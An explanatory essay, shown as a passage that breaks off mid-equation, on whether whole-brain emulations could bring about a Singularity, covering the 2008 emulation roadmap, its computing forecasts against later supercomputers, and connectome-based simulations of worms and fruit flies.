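# Whole-Brain Emulation and the Singularity: Would Copied Human Minds Be Enough?

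## The question: minds that can be copied but are no cleverer

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan the brain in enough detail to record its neurons and the connections between them, build a software model of them, and run it. If the scan and the model were good enough, the software would behave much as the person would. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. The Singularity is a looser term for a change driven by created minds and large enough to make earlier expectations useless.

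Writers on the future often link whole-brain emulation to the Singularity, but copying a mind does not make it cleverer. The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks emulations could transform the world economy, granted in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that an emulation "could merely do what that brain can already do", if perhaps faster. A million copies of a competent chemist would be a million competent chemists, none cleverer than the first. People disagree about whether this matters. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern finds it hard to believe that millions or billions of human-level minds could fail to produce a Singularity "through sheer numbers". Others hold that a Singularity requires a mind better than any human one, and that no number of ordinary minds amounts to that.

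### Emulation and simulation

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that gives the same outputs as the original from the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. It defines an emulation as a model that produces those outputs through the same internal causes as the original, down to some chosen level of biological detail.

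Their example is a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the diarist would either recall the event or report having no memory of it.

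The distinction between simulation and emulation comes from the field's founding roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which defines it in symbols in a footnote. At time t, the brain has state x(t), input I and output O(t). Its state changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output depends on its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t) and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it starts near the brain's state and its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. The diary model produces some of the right outputs, but by a different rule from the brain's.

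Requiring an emulation to match a brain's behaviour exactly is too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the model and the brain diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulated chemist would then do something the living one might have done, though not exactly what the living one does.

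On Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, the builders would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the update rules by which neurons and synapses change state, but they would not need to know how the chemist thinks. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares the job to moving a program onto a new kind of machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program. This is also why emulations are assumed to start out no cleverer than people, since copying a mind without understanding it gives the builders no obvious way to improve it.

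We can set aside whether an emulation would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the one scanned, except where the answers change what emulations would do. An emulated chemist would do the same chemistry whether or not it felt anything. But fewer people will volunteer for a destructive scan if they believe it is simply death.

### What a software mind can do that a person cannot

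Most of an emulation's special abilities come from wiring that Hanson supposes its hardware will have, which can read out the complete state of the mind and write it back in. The state can then be stored as a file, which serves as a backup and, if nobody runs it, is also a paused mind. Sending the file over a communication line moves the mind to another city. Writing it into a second machine while the first keeps running makes a copy, and the two minds share a past but diverge as their experiences differ.

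A copied mind can start work immediately. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, contrasts this with the nine months of gestation and two or even three decades it takes before a human child can do productive work. In Hanson's example, a copy of a contract lawyer can practice contract law from its first day. Sotala also describes a stranger use of copying, which he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman. An employer could save a mind when it is rested and keen, run it until it tires, then delete it and restart from the saved state, so that the worker is always fresh.

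Speed is the next advantage. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which he notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles. That ratio of ten million doesn't predict how fast an emulation would think, because a computer needs many cycles to work out what one neuron does next. But even a small speed advantage adds up. Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

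Adding more processors may not increase speed much, either. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, under which n processors speed up a program by a factor of 1/((1−f) + f/n) if a fraction f of it can run in parallel. If 95% of the work is parallel, the speedup can't exceed a factor of 20, however many processors are used. The brain is highly parallel, which helps, but running a mind a thousand times faster than a person would require very little of the computation to be sequential.

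Editing an emulation could break the premise that it is no cleverer than a human. Bostrom suggests experimenting with adding neurons to some area of an emulation's cortex, or changing how easily the neurons there fire. Sotala imagines trying this on thousands of copies and deleting the failures. If an edit worked, the result might well be cleverer than any human. The question here is therefore about emulations that nobody has improved, and arguments that rely on editing don't answer it.

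Early emulations could not swap memories, though people tend to expect this of software minds. Bostrom observes that direct transfer needs a standard format for what a mind knows, and brains have none. If a thousand copies of the chemist spent the year on different projects, they would have to tell each other what they had learned.

### What stays as hard as before

The claim that emulations gain no new power over hard problems comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If n is the size, such as the number of cities on a delivery route, one method might take n² steps and another 2ⁿ, which doubles each time n goes up by one. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, the two methods compare as follows:

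| Size n | Method taking n² steps | Method taking 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about a microsecond | about a second |
| 60 | about 4 microseconds | about 37 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | about 40 trillion years |

A complexity class is a set of problems grouped by this kind of growth. The class P holds the problems that some method solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. NP holds those for which a proposed answer can be checked that quickly. One NP problem is whether some round trip through n cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Anyone can check a given route by adding up the distances, but no known method for finding such a route avoids explosive growth on every possible map. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether NP holds any other problems is still an open question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity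 Theory* calls a "famous conjecture".

Now put the chemist on a computer. Each moment of brain activity costs the machine some number of operations, which may be enormous but does not depend on the problem the chemist is thinking about. If the chemist's method took 2ⁿ steps in the brain, it takes c × 2ⁿ on the machine, where c is a constant that depends on the hardware. A faster machine makes c smaller and leaves the 2ⁿ alone. Complexity classes ignore constants by design, so the method stays where it was. The class of the problem does not move either: the computer scientist Alan Cobham argued in 1965, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts, that such difficulty belongs to the problem itself. (A quantum computer might do better on some problems, but a brain model running on an ordinary computer gets no benefit from that.)

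Adding copies runs into the same limit. Suppose a million emulations split a 2ⁿ search among themselves with no waste. A million is about 2²⁰, so in the time one emulation needs for a problem of size 60, all of them together can solve one of size 80. With an n² method, they could solve a problem a thousand times larger than one emulation could in the same time. More copies therefore help a great deal on some tasks and very little on others, and much of the dispute is about which kind of task matters.

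Emulating a mind therefore does not give it a new algorithmic capability, meaning the ability to solve a kind of problem with fundamentally better scaling than before. An emulated mathematician could still discover a better algorithm, just as the living one could.

### Four meanings of "Singularity"

People who disagree about whether emulations would bring a Singularity are often using the word for different events.

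The oldest of these is the intelligence explosion. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) breaks the argument into three steps, in which machines first equal human intelligence, then exceed it, then vastly exceed it. A working emulation would achieve the first step, but copying it or speeding it up would not by itself achieve the second, because Chalmers assumes that a mind that merely runs faster is no more intelligent.

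Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave "Singularity" its popular meaning of "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He also wrote of a runaway "beyond any hope of control". By this definition, the Singularity has arrived once people can neither foresee nor steer what happens next, whether or not a cleverer mind is the cause. Vinge thought, however, that only a cleverer mind could cause it. He wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it the world would get a glut of technical riches it never properly absorbed.

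Hanson uses "Singularity" in an economic sense, to mean another jump in growth like those that followed farming and the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. The doubling time fell to about 900 years after the invention of farming, and world output has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold the first time and 60-fold the second. Another jump of that size would cut the 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson's printed range, a week to a month, is faster than his own figures imply.) Two jumps are little evidence for a forecast, and Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the magazine had made his opening bolder than his draft by changing his claim that such a break "may" come into a claim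 that he expects one.

In the strictest, most mathematical sense of "singularity", something becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose designers take two years to double the speed of computers, and they run on those computers themselves. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years, by which time speed has passed every finite level. An economy that doubles every month, by contrast, is finite at every date. The designers don't have to get any cleverer, so in principle emulations could produce this kind of singularity. Chalmers accepts that infinite speed is physically impossible because energy is finite, and Sotala adds the practical obstacle that somebody has to build each new computer.

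### The two positions

Those who think copies would be enough start from the scarcity of skilled labour. By Hanson's account, about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and skilled people take decades to produce. He guesses that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. The supply of trained labour would then depend on factories and electricity, and the economy could grow as fast as people build computers. Hanson says outright that the machines need not become more intelligent, as long as they do most important mental work as well as humans do. Gwern adds that redefining mortality and speeding up neuroscience would also be changes large enough to count as a singularity.

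Those who think copies would fall short argue that they would only add more of what the world already has. Good was replying in part to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but argued that for perhaps twice the money the next machine would be ultraintelligent. On this view, a human-level mind matters as a step towards a better one. If the next step is very hard, as the novelist Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a population of emulations could remain at human level for a long time. Naam accepts that emulations could have backups, copies and faster hardware, and he calls the arrival of digital minds "a big deal", though he would not call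 it a Singularity.

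## The 2008 roadmap: what emulating a human brain would take

On 26 and 27 May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, held a workshop on how one might emulate a human brain. The participants worked on computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. The workshop led to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, published in 2008. Carboncopies, whose website hosts a group preparing a revised edition, describes the 2008 text as a compilation of articles by the participants.

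The workshop avoided social consequences, theory of mind, personal identity and ethics, on the grounds that people could discuss these better once they knew more about the brain. The roadmap therefore says almost nothing about a Singularity, and it also says little about economics. Sandberg and Bostrom state in one line that the impact of copyable brains "could be immense", citing Hanson, and later discuss when companies might start to fund the research and what those companies could own. Hanson, who had attended the workshop, called the finished report "a major milestone" on Overcoming Bias, and emulation "the most likely cause of the next singularity". The roadmap is thus evidence about the engineering, rather than a second, independent argument that emulations would transform the economy.

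For the engineering, Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed a rule from the writer Nick Szabo, who said that anyone designing a technology nobody can build yet should list its untested assumptions and experiments that would test them. Most of the roadmap is an attempt to follow that rule.

### Parts and local rules

The central hypothesis is that knowing the brain's parts and their update rules is enough to emulate it, even if nobody understands the whole. Suppose the brain ties an object's colour and shape together by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. A model with the right neurons and connections would produce the same rhythm, even if its builders didn't know that the rhythm mattered.

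In Sandberg and Bostrom's account, builders would need some understanding of the brain. They would need a theory of what the tissue's features do to decide which ones to record, and they would have to recognise when the finished model was malfunctioning. Sandberg and Bostrom expect builders to end up with a broad grasp of many low-level processes and a much poorer one of how thought arises from them. They add that if people did reach a high-level understanding of the mind, that knowledge could probably be used to build artificial intelligence directly, which would remove some of the reasons for emulating anybody.

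### The assumptions, and what would refute them

The most important assumption is scale separation, which means that events below some level of detail can be summarised without changing what happens above it. For example, a programmer can predict what a computer chip will do from its bits, without tracking the electric currents underneath. Scale separation fails in turbulent fluids, where small eddies keep altering large ones and cannot be replaced by a summary. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the brain might have such a cut-off at the synapse, where a simple model of signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry. Another possible cut-off is the step from individual molecules to concentrations.

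Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation fails if no such cut-off exists, because a model that left out the lower levels would leave out causes of the behaviour it was meant to reproduce. They cite an experiment in which Houweling and Brecht swayed an animal's sensory decision by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances can evidently grow. Any serious emulation would include every neuron, so this would be a problem only if single molecules could have the same effect. Some synapses do contain so few molecules of certain kinds that chance collisions affect what happens next. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that a model can add random noise with the same statistics, which should work unless the brain's noise has some hidden pattern. They propose to settle the question by emulating small pieces of nervous system at several levels of detail and comparing each version with the real tissue.

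The roadmap also assumes computability, meaning that either a Turing machine (the standard idealised computer) can compute what the brain does, or the parts it can't compute make no difference to behaviour. A clear example of a person doing something that no Turing machine could do would refute this. Repeated failure of emulation with no other explanation would be weaker evidence against it. A modest number of bits is more precise than the brain, because real synapses are unreliable and neurons are electrically noisy, and this answers the common objection that brains are analogue. A number stored in M bits has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or roughly 6 decibels per bit, so 16 bits give about 96 decibels.

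Quantum effects would be a bigger problem. Sandberg and Bostrom cite the physicist Max Tegmark's estimates that quantum states in neurons break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate. If he is wrong and thought depends on such states, an ordinary computer could not run the model, and the scanning methods proposed so far would miss those states.

Two further assumptions concern tractability. The first, component tractability, is that researchers can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to model them. It would be false if some type of synapse behaved in ways nobody could predict, however much data they had. An incomplete list of the brain's signalling chemicals is a less serious problem. In 2008 researchers knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, which change how neurons respond to other signals. Sandberg and Bostrom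 thought an emulation would very likely need the undiscovered ones too, but expected them to work much like those already known.

Simulation tractability means that the model can run on a computer that people can actually build. This depends on where scale separation occurs. If an emulation had to follow individual molecules, the roadmap estimates that it would need 10⁴³ FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), which even the roadmap's optimistic trend doesn't reach until 2111.

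Finally, they assume that emulating the brain and some parts of the body is enough, which they call brain-centredness. If an accurate brain model failed to behave normally because it needed something in the rest of the body, that would count against the assumption. The spinal cord poses a mild version of this problem. It does some learning of its own, so an emulated brain attached to a generic cord might spend months in something like rehabilitation, with its simulated body largely paralysed. Engineers could avoid this by scanning the cord too, which would add little work because it has only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain.

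### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of success criteria. Economic arguments about emulations need the one marked 6a.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2. Brain database | The scan matched to the parts list, object by object |
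| 3. Functional brain emulation | Brain-like activity, such as recognisable sleep and waking states |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning, though not any particular person's |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity more like the scanned brain's than like any other brain's |
| **6a. Social role-fit emulation** | **The ability to fill a social role, such as a normal human job** |
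| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Being the same person as the original, or a surviving continuation |

Hanson's contract lawyer has to meet 6a, by practising law, but not 6b or 6c. Sandberg and Bostrom think that reaching 6a requires no strong metaphysical assumptions, but that 6b requires that the same mental state can exist in different physical materials.

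But the roadmap examines only criteria 1 to 5, because it treats the sixth group as poorly understood and hard to test. It therefore stops one step short of what the economic argument needs, and that step may not be trivial. Criterion 5 requires only that the emulation resemble its original more than it resembles anyone else. A badly impaired emulation of the lawyer could meet that criterion and still be unable to draft a contract.

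Such an impairment would most obviously affect learning. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation whose synapses could not change would be like a severely confused person who forms no new memories. Other slow processes matter less at first. Sandberg and Bostrom think a model could leave out the growth of new neurons if it only had to behave faithfully for a few days. That might be long enough for some employers, since under a scheme Sotala took from Shulman, an employer keeps restarting the same rested worker from a saved state, and no run needs to last longer than a shift.

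Researchers could test whether memories survive scanning and emulation by training a snail or an insect, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation still gives the trained response. The roadmap puts small invertebrates before mice, and mice before larger mammals and people.

### How much detail

John Fiala, a neuroscientist at the workshop, proposed a scale of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom adapted into eleven levels, with higher numbers for more detailed models.

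| Level | What the model contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3. Analogue network population | Groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual neurons, when they fire, and the state of their synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | As above, plus ion channels, voltages and currents within each neuron |
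| 6. Metabolome | As above, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7. Proteome | As above, plus protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8. States of protein complexes | As above, plus how proteins have joined together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | As above, plus where in the cell they are |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
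| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Coarse models need little computing power, but building one requires already knowing what whole brain regions compute. Fine models require less of this knowledge because the mechanics of molecules are well understood, but they need far more computing power to keep track of about 10²⁵ molecules.

In an informal poll, the attendees roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6. Two people were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might have to go down to levels 8 or 9, though mature ones could mostly run at 4 or 5. That distinction is sensible because early builders won't know what they can safely leave out. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual, and that a full account of what neurons compute probably needed level 6 or finer. The poll recorded the opinions of people interested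 enough to attend, and nobody has since measured what level is needed. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as unresolved.

For levels 4 to 6, the attendees agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The thinnest nerve fibres and the necks of the tiny spines where many synapses sit are about 50 nanometres wide, and tracing them through dense tissue requires several pixels across that width.

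### From tissue to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first scans to be destructive. Technicians would fix a dead brain chemically or freeze it, cut it into very thin slices, and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. In 2008 a prototype at Harvard could already cut tissue into sections under 50 nanometres thick and collect them on a long plastic tape. The resolution was good enough, but the amount of tissue in a whole brain made the job difficult.

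A human brain of about 1.4 litres contains roughly 1.1 × 10²¹ blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. (The roadmap elsewhere gives 1.4 × 10²¹, but the smaller figure follows from the volume.) A microscope that recorded a million blocks a second would need 35 million years to scan them all. Sandberg and Bostrom imagined a thousand microscopes, each with a thousand electron beams, which would take 35 years. If only a tenth of the brain needed the finest resolution, the scan would take about three and a half years. Cutting the slices would take another three and a half years on a thousand machines, each ten times faster than the prototype. This would be slow and expensive, but it would require no new physics.

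Software then has to turn the pictures into a model by tracing every cell membrane, finding the synapses, and working out which neuron connects to which. In 2008 people did much of this by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. At that rate a brain would take one person more than a hundred billion years, so the plan depends on automating this work.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought automated tracing looked achievable, but they worried more about working out function from the images. A map of the neurons and their synapses, called a connectome, doesn't by itself show how strongly each synapse acts. Electron microscopy can usually distinguish synapses that excite the next neuron from those that inhibit it by their appearance. But some synapses are "silent": they lack a particular receptor and pass on no ordinary signal until something activates them. In electron micrographs they look the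 same as working ones. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a newer technique might help, in which a technician stains the slices for one protein, photographs them, washes out the stain and repeats this for another protein. They called estimating a model's settings from images the hardest and least understood part of the whole programme.

Running the model is conceptually simpler. The usual method at level 5 divides each neuron into short compartments, like sections of electrical cable, and calculates the voltage in each one many times a second. The amount of computation depends heavily on the equations. For the body of a neuron alone, the classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the ion channels physically, take about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. A simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and reproduces most of the same firing patterns. Nobody knew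 whether shortcuts like his preserved everything that mattered, but if they did, the computation required would fall about a hundredfold.

As an example of simulations at the time, Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 model by Djurfeldt and colleagues of 22 million neurons with six compartments each. Simulating one second of activity took about 99 minutes of supercomputer time. An emulation would also need a body and surroundings, but these would add little computation. A convincing virtual world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what emulating the brain would require.

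### The computing estimates, checked

These are the estimates for the three levels the workshop favoured. The processing figures are for a human brain running in real time, so that simulating one second takes one second. According to the headings, each date is the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough hardware.

| Level | Memory | Year for memory | Processing | Year, commodity computers | Year, supercomputers |
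|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 8,000 terabytes | 2019 | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10,000 terabytes | 2019 | 10²² FLOP/s | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | 1,000,000 terabytes | 2029 | 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 2087 | 2044 |

The two columns of processing dates come from different trends. Sandberg and Bostrom found that computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

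The spiking-network row is easy to check by hand. Its memory figure is right: 10¹⁵ connections at 8 bytes each make 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 8,000 terabytes. For processing, Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10 operations per connection at each step and 1,000 steps per second. That gives

10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s,

which is ten times the 10¹⁸ in their table. Counting neurons instead of connections doesn't rescue the figure, because it gives only 10¹⁵. With 10¹⁴ connections the sum would work, and Fiala used that number in an estimate they list elsewhere, so perhaps two counts got mixed. The slip costs one factor of ten, which moves the supercomputer date from 2019 to about 2023 and the commodity date from 2042 to about 2048.

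The electrophysiology row is ambiguous in a similar way. It lists 10³ operations per millisecond for each of 10¹⁵ compartments, which comes to 10²¹ FLOP/s. The printed 10²² follows only if each compartment needs 10³ operations per step, at 10⁴ steps per second. The figures in the metabolome row multiply correctly.

A more important problem is the price. Sandberg and Bostrom's formula for supercomputers is

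millions of FLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((year − 2008)/3.7).

The roadmap's supercomputer dates fit a budget of about $100 million, while its commodity dates fit $1 million. A footnote also supports the larger figure for supercomputers, since it dates a coarser level of emulation to 2008 because of Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that by the roadmap's account cost about $100 million. With $1 million in both columns, the supercomputer dates become roughly 2026, 2041 and 2052. The first of these is the date for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which the roadmap gives as 2019.

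Sandberg and Bostrom called the inputs to their estimates "quite debatable" and pointed out that a tenfold increase in the computing required would add only about five years to the timeline. The estimates they collected from other people range from about 10¹² operations a second, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle got by scaling up from the retina, to 10²⁸, which is based on the assumption that structures inside each cell do the computing. The spiking-network estimate has held up fairly well. It works out to 10 million FLOP/s per neuron, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimated 0.3 to 4 million for a mouse neuron, using models with at most five compartments.

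### The machines that people built

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first computer to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard benchmark. It reached 1.102 × 10¹⁸ in June 2022, according to TOP500 (2022), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. The roadmap's date was 2019, and an error of three years is respectable for a forecast made in 2008.

The forecast was less accurate on price. Capacity's *El Capitan topples Frontier as a new exascale supercomputer leads the Top500* reports that El Capitan performs 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and was a $600 million project. That is about 2,800 million FLOP/s per dollar, compared with roughly 10 million for Roadrunner in 2008. Performance per dollar grew about 280-fold in sixteen years, or tenfold every 6.5 years. This is close to the rate Sandberg and Bostrom found for ordinary computers, but much slower than the tenfold every 3.7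 years on which they based their supercomputer dates.

The fastest supercomputers have also fallen behind the roadmap's trend, which implies about 10²⁰ FLOP/s by the end of 2026. LineShine in Shenzhen, the fastest machine in the November 2026 ranking, runs at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026), about 2% of the forecast.

However, the Top500 ranking no longer shows where most of the computing power is, because chips now go mainly to AI data centres, few of which appear in it. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI that puts the combined power of the largest known AI data centres at 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. The two biggest sites account for 2.1 million of those. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so the two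 biggest sites together can perform around 2 × 10²¹. All the sites together exceed 10²², the roadmap's requirement for electrophysiology.

This is not a like-for-like comparison. The supercomputer ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, while AI chips get their speed from much shorter numbers. A brain model might tolerate those because neurons are noisy, and Sandberg and Bostrom set aside only one byte per variable at levels 5 and 6. But the sites are scattered across the world and cost vastly more than $100 million. The parts of an emulation also have to exchange signals constantly. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the links between processors, not raw processing power, are now the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized simulations, so a count of FLOP/s is a weaker guide to feasibility than it seemed in 2008.

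### "Before mid-century"

Sandberg and Bostrom's rough conclusion was that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough, with simple mammals one or two decades earlier. The date depends on which computing trend is used. The supercomputer date for that level is 2033, or 2041 for $1 million, but the commodity date is 2068. At the pace of improvement between Roadrunner and El Capitan, $100 million would buy 10²² FLOP/s in about 2054, and $1 billion would buy it in the late 2040s. Two machines are weak evidence of a trend, and AI chips may well improve faster. Still, based on supercomputers so far, mid-century looks roughly right for a very well-funded project but too early for a cheap one.

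All of these are dates for hardware. They assume that by then somebody has scanned a brain and knows how to turn the scan into a working model, and the roadmap has no comparable dates for those steps. Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing was the easiest part to forecast, because gamers and businesses pay for better chips whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Handling brain tissue on an industrial scale and reading function from images had few researchers and little commercial demand, so there was no trend to extend. They called the whole document a first draft. (Sandberg returned to the dates in 2014 with a model that treats the uncertainties as probabilities.)

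*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* explains why the order in which the required technologies arrive matters. If computing power comes last, people will have warning before the first human emulation. A macaque has about 14% as many synapses as a human and a mouse about 0.1%, so under the roadmap's two hardware trends, a mouse emulation would arrive 11 to 19 years before a human one, and a macaque emulation three to five years before. The first human emulation would then need one of the largest computers in the world, and running a second would require another computer of that size.

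If neuroscience or scan interpretation is the last problem to be solved, powerful enough computers will already exist. Progress from emulating simple animals to emulating people could then be quick, and small projects with modest computers could achieve it. When the first emulation works, there would be a hardware surplus, meaning more computing power than one emulation needs, and the owners of that hardware could fill it with copies almost immediately.

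## Experiments: simulated worms, flies, mice and human-sized networks

In 2008 nobody could properly test the roadmap's central hypothesis, that a brain's parts and their local update rules are enough to reproduce what it does, because biologists had a complete connectome of only one animal, a tiny worm. They now have several connectomes of the adult fruit fly, and programmers have turned them into running networks, some of which do things that flies do. It is often hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the wiring and how much from what the programmers added.

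### Making the map

Most mapping projects still work much as the roadmap described, with electron microscopes photographing thin slices and software tracing the neurons through them. People then correct the software's mistakes, a job known as proofreading.

The first map of an animal's neurons, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, took 15 years. John White and colleagues traced the neurons through printed photographs with coloured pens and published the map in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

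Even after that fall, large brains would be expensive to trace. At $100 a neuron, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Neurons in larger brains also take up more room. By the figures in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the same research, a mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but 10,000 times the volume, so there is about twenty times as much tissue to trace per neuron. The summary's chart nevertheless extends the trend to about $1 a neuron by 2030.

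Estimates of the cost and time needed to map a whole mouse brain differ widely. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that estimated $200–300 million for imaging, another $7–21 billion for human proofreading, and up to 17 years for the job. Maximilian Schons, who wrote the essay and also led the *State of Brain Emulation* project, thinks that about five years and $100 million would now be enough.

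Schons is relying partly on expansion microscopy, which uses a polymer to swell tissue to about twenty times its normal size so that light microscopes can pick out connections that used to need an electron microscope. He also expects protein barcodes to help. Developed by the nonprofit E11 Bio, these combinations of proteins give each neuron its own colour under the microscope, so software can match two pieces of the same cell even where the trace between them has broken. Finally, Google's tracing program PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. In 2008, tracing one cubic micrometre by hand took an hour or two.

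Even at PATHFINDER's rate, a mouse brain of roughly 500 cubic millimetres needs 7.4 million hours of proofreading, the equivalent of about 170 people working day and night for five years. That seems feasible. The $100 million is harder to believe, because it is less than Wellcome's figure for imaging alone. It depends on light microscopes replacing electron microscopes for the whole brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have imaged samples of mouse cortex in enough detail for this, and whole mouse brains quickly enough, but combining the two is still future work.

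### A worm with 302 neurons

No one has built a convincing digital *C. elegans*, even though the worm has just 302 neurons and its wiring has been public for forty years. OpenWorm, a community project, started in 2011 with the goal of simulating the entire animal. Its simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm can't react to what it touches. The team also had to take many of the model's parameter values from other species, because few people had measured the electrical properties of worm neurons.

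Zhao and colleagues closed that loop in 2024 with a model called BAAIWorm. They modelled 136 of the neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and attached them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. They checked their single-cell models against electrical recordings from five real neurons. The connectome doesn't give connection strengths, so they used an optimisation program to adjust these until the network's activity resembled that of living worms. The finished model zigzags towards attractive chemicals, as real worms do, and removing its synapses or gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) impairs its forward movement.

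Zhao and colleagues fitted the model to recorded activity, so its match with that activity is not a prediction. The zigzagging is better evidence, but it is only one behaviour, and the model leaves out more than half of the nervous system.

The map also leaves out a lot of the worm's signalling. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these chemicals, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included them.

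Another approach ignores the wiring and learns from recordings of neural activity. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Errors shrank as they added data, and if that trend continued, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### The adult fruit fly

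In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. In the same year Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley turned the map into a running network with hardly any adjustable numbers. Every neuron in it obeys the same two equations, with time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts:

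20 × dv/dt = −52 − v + g

5 × dg/dt = −g

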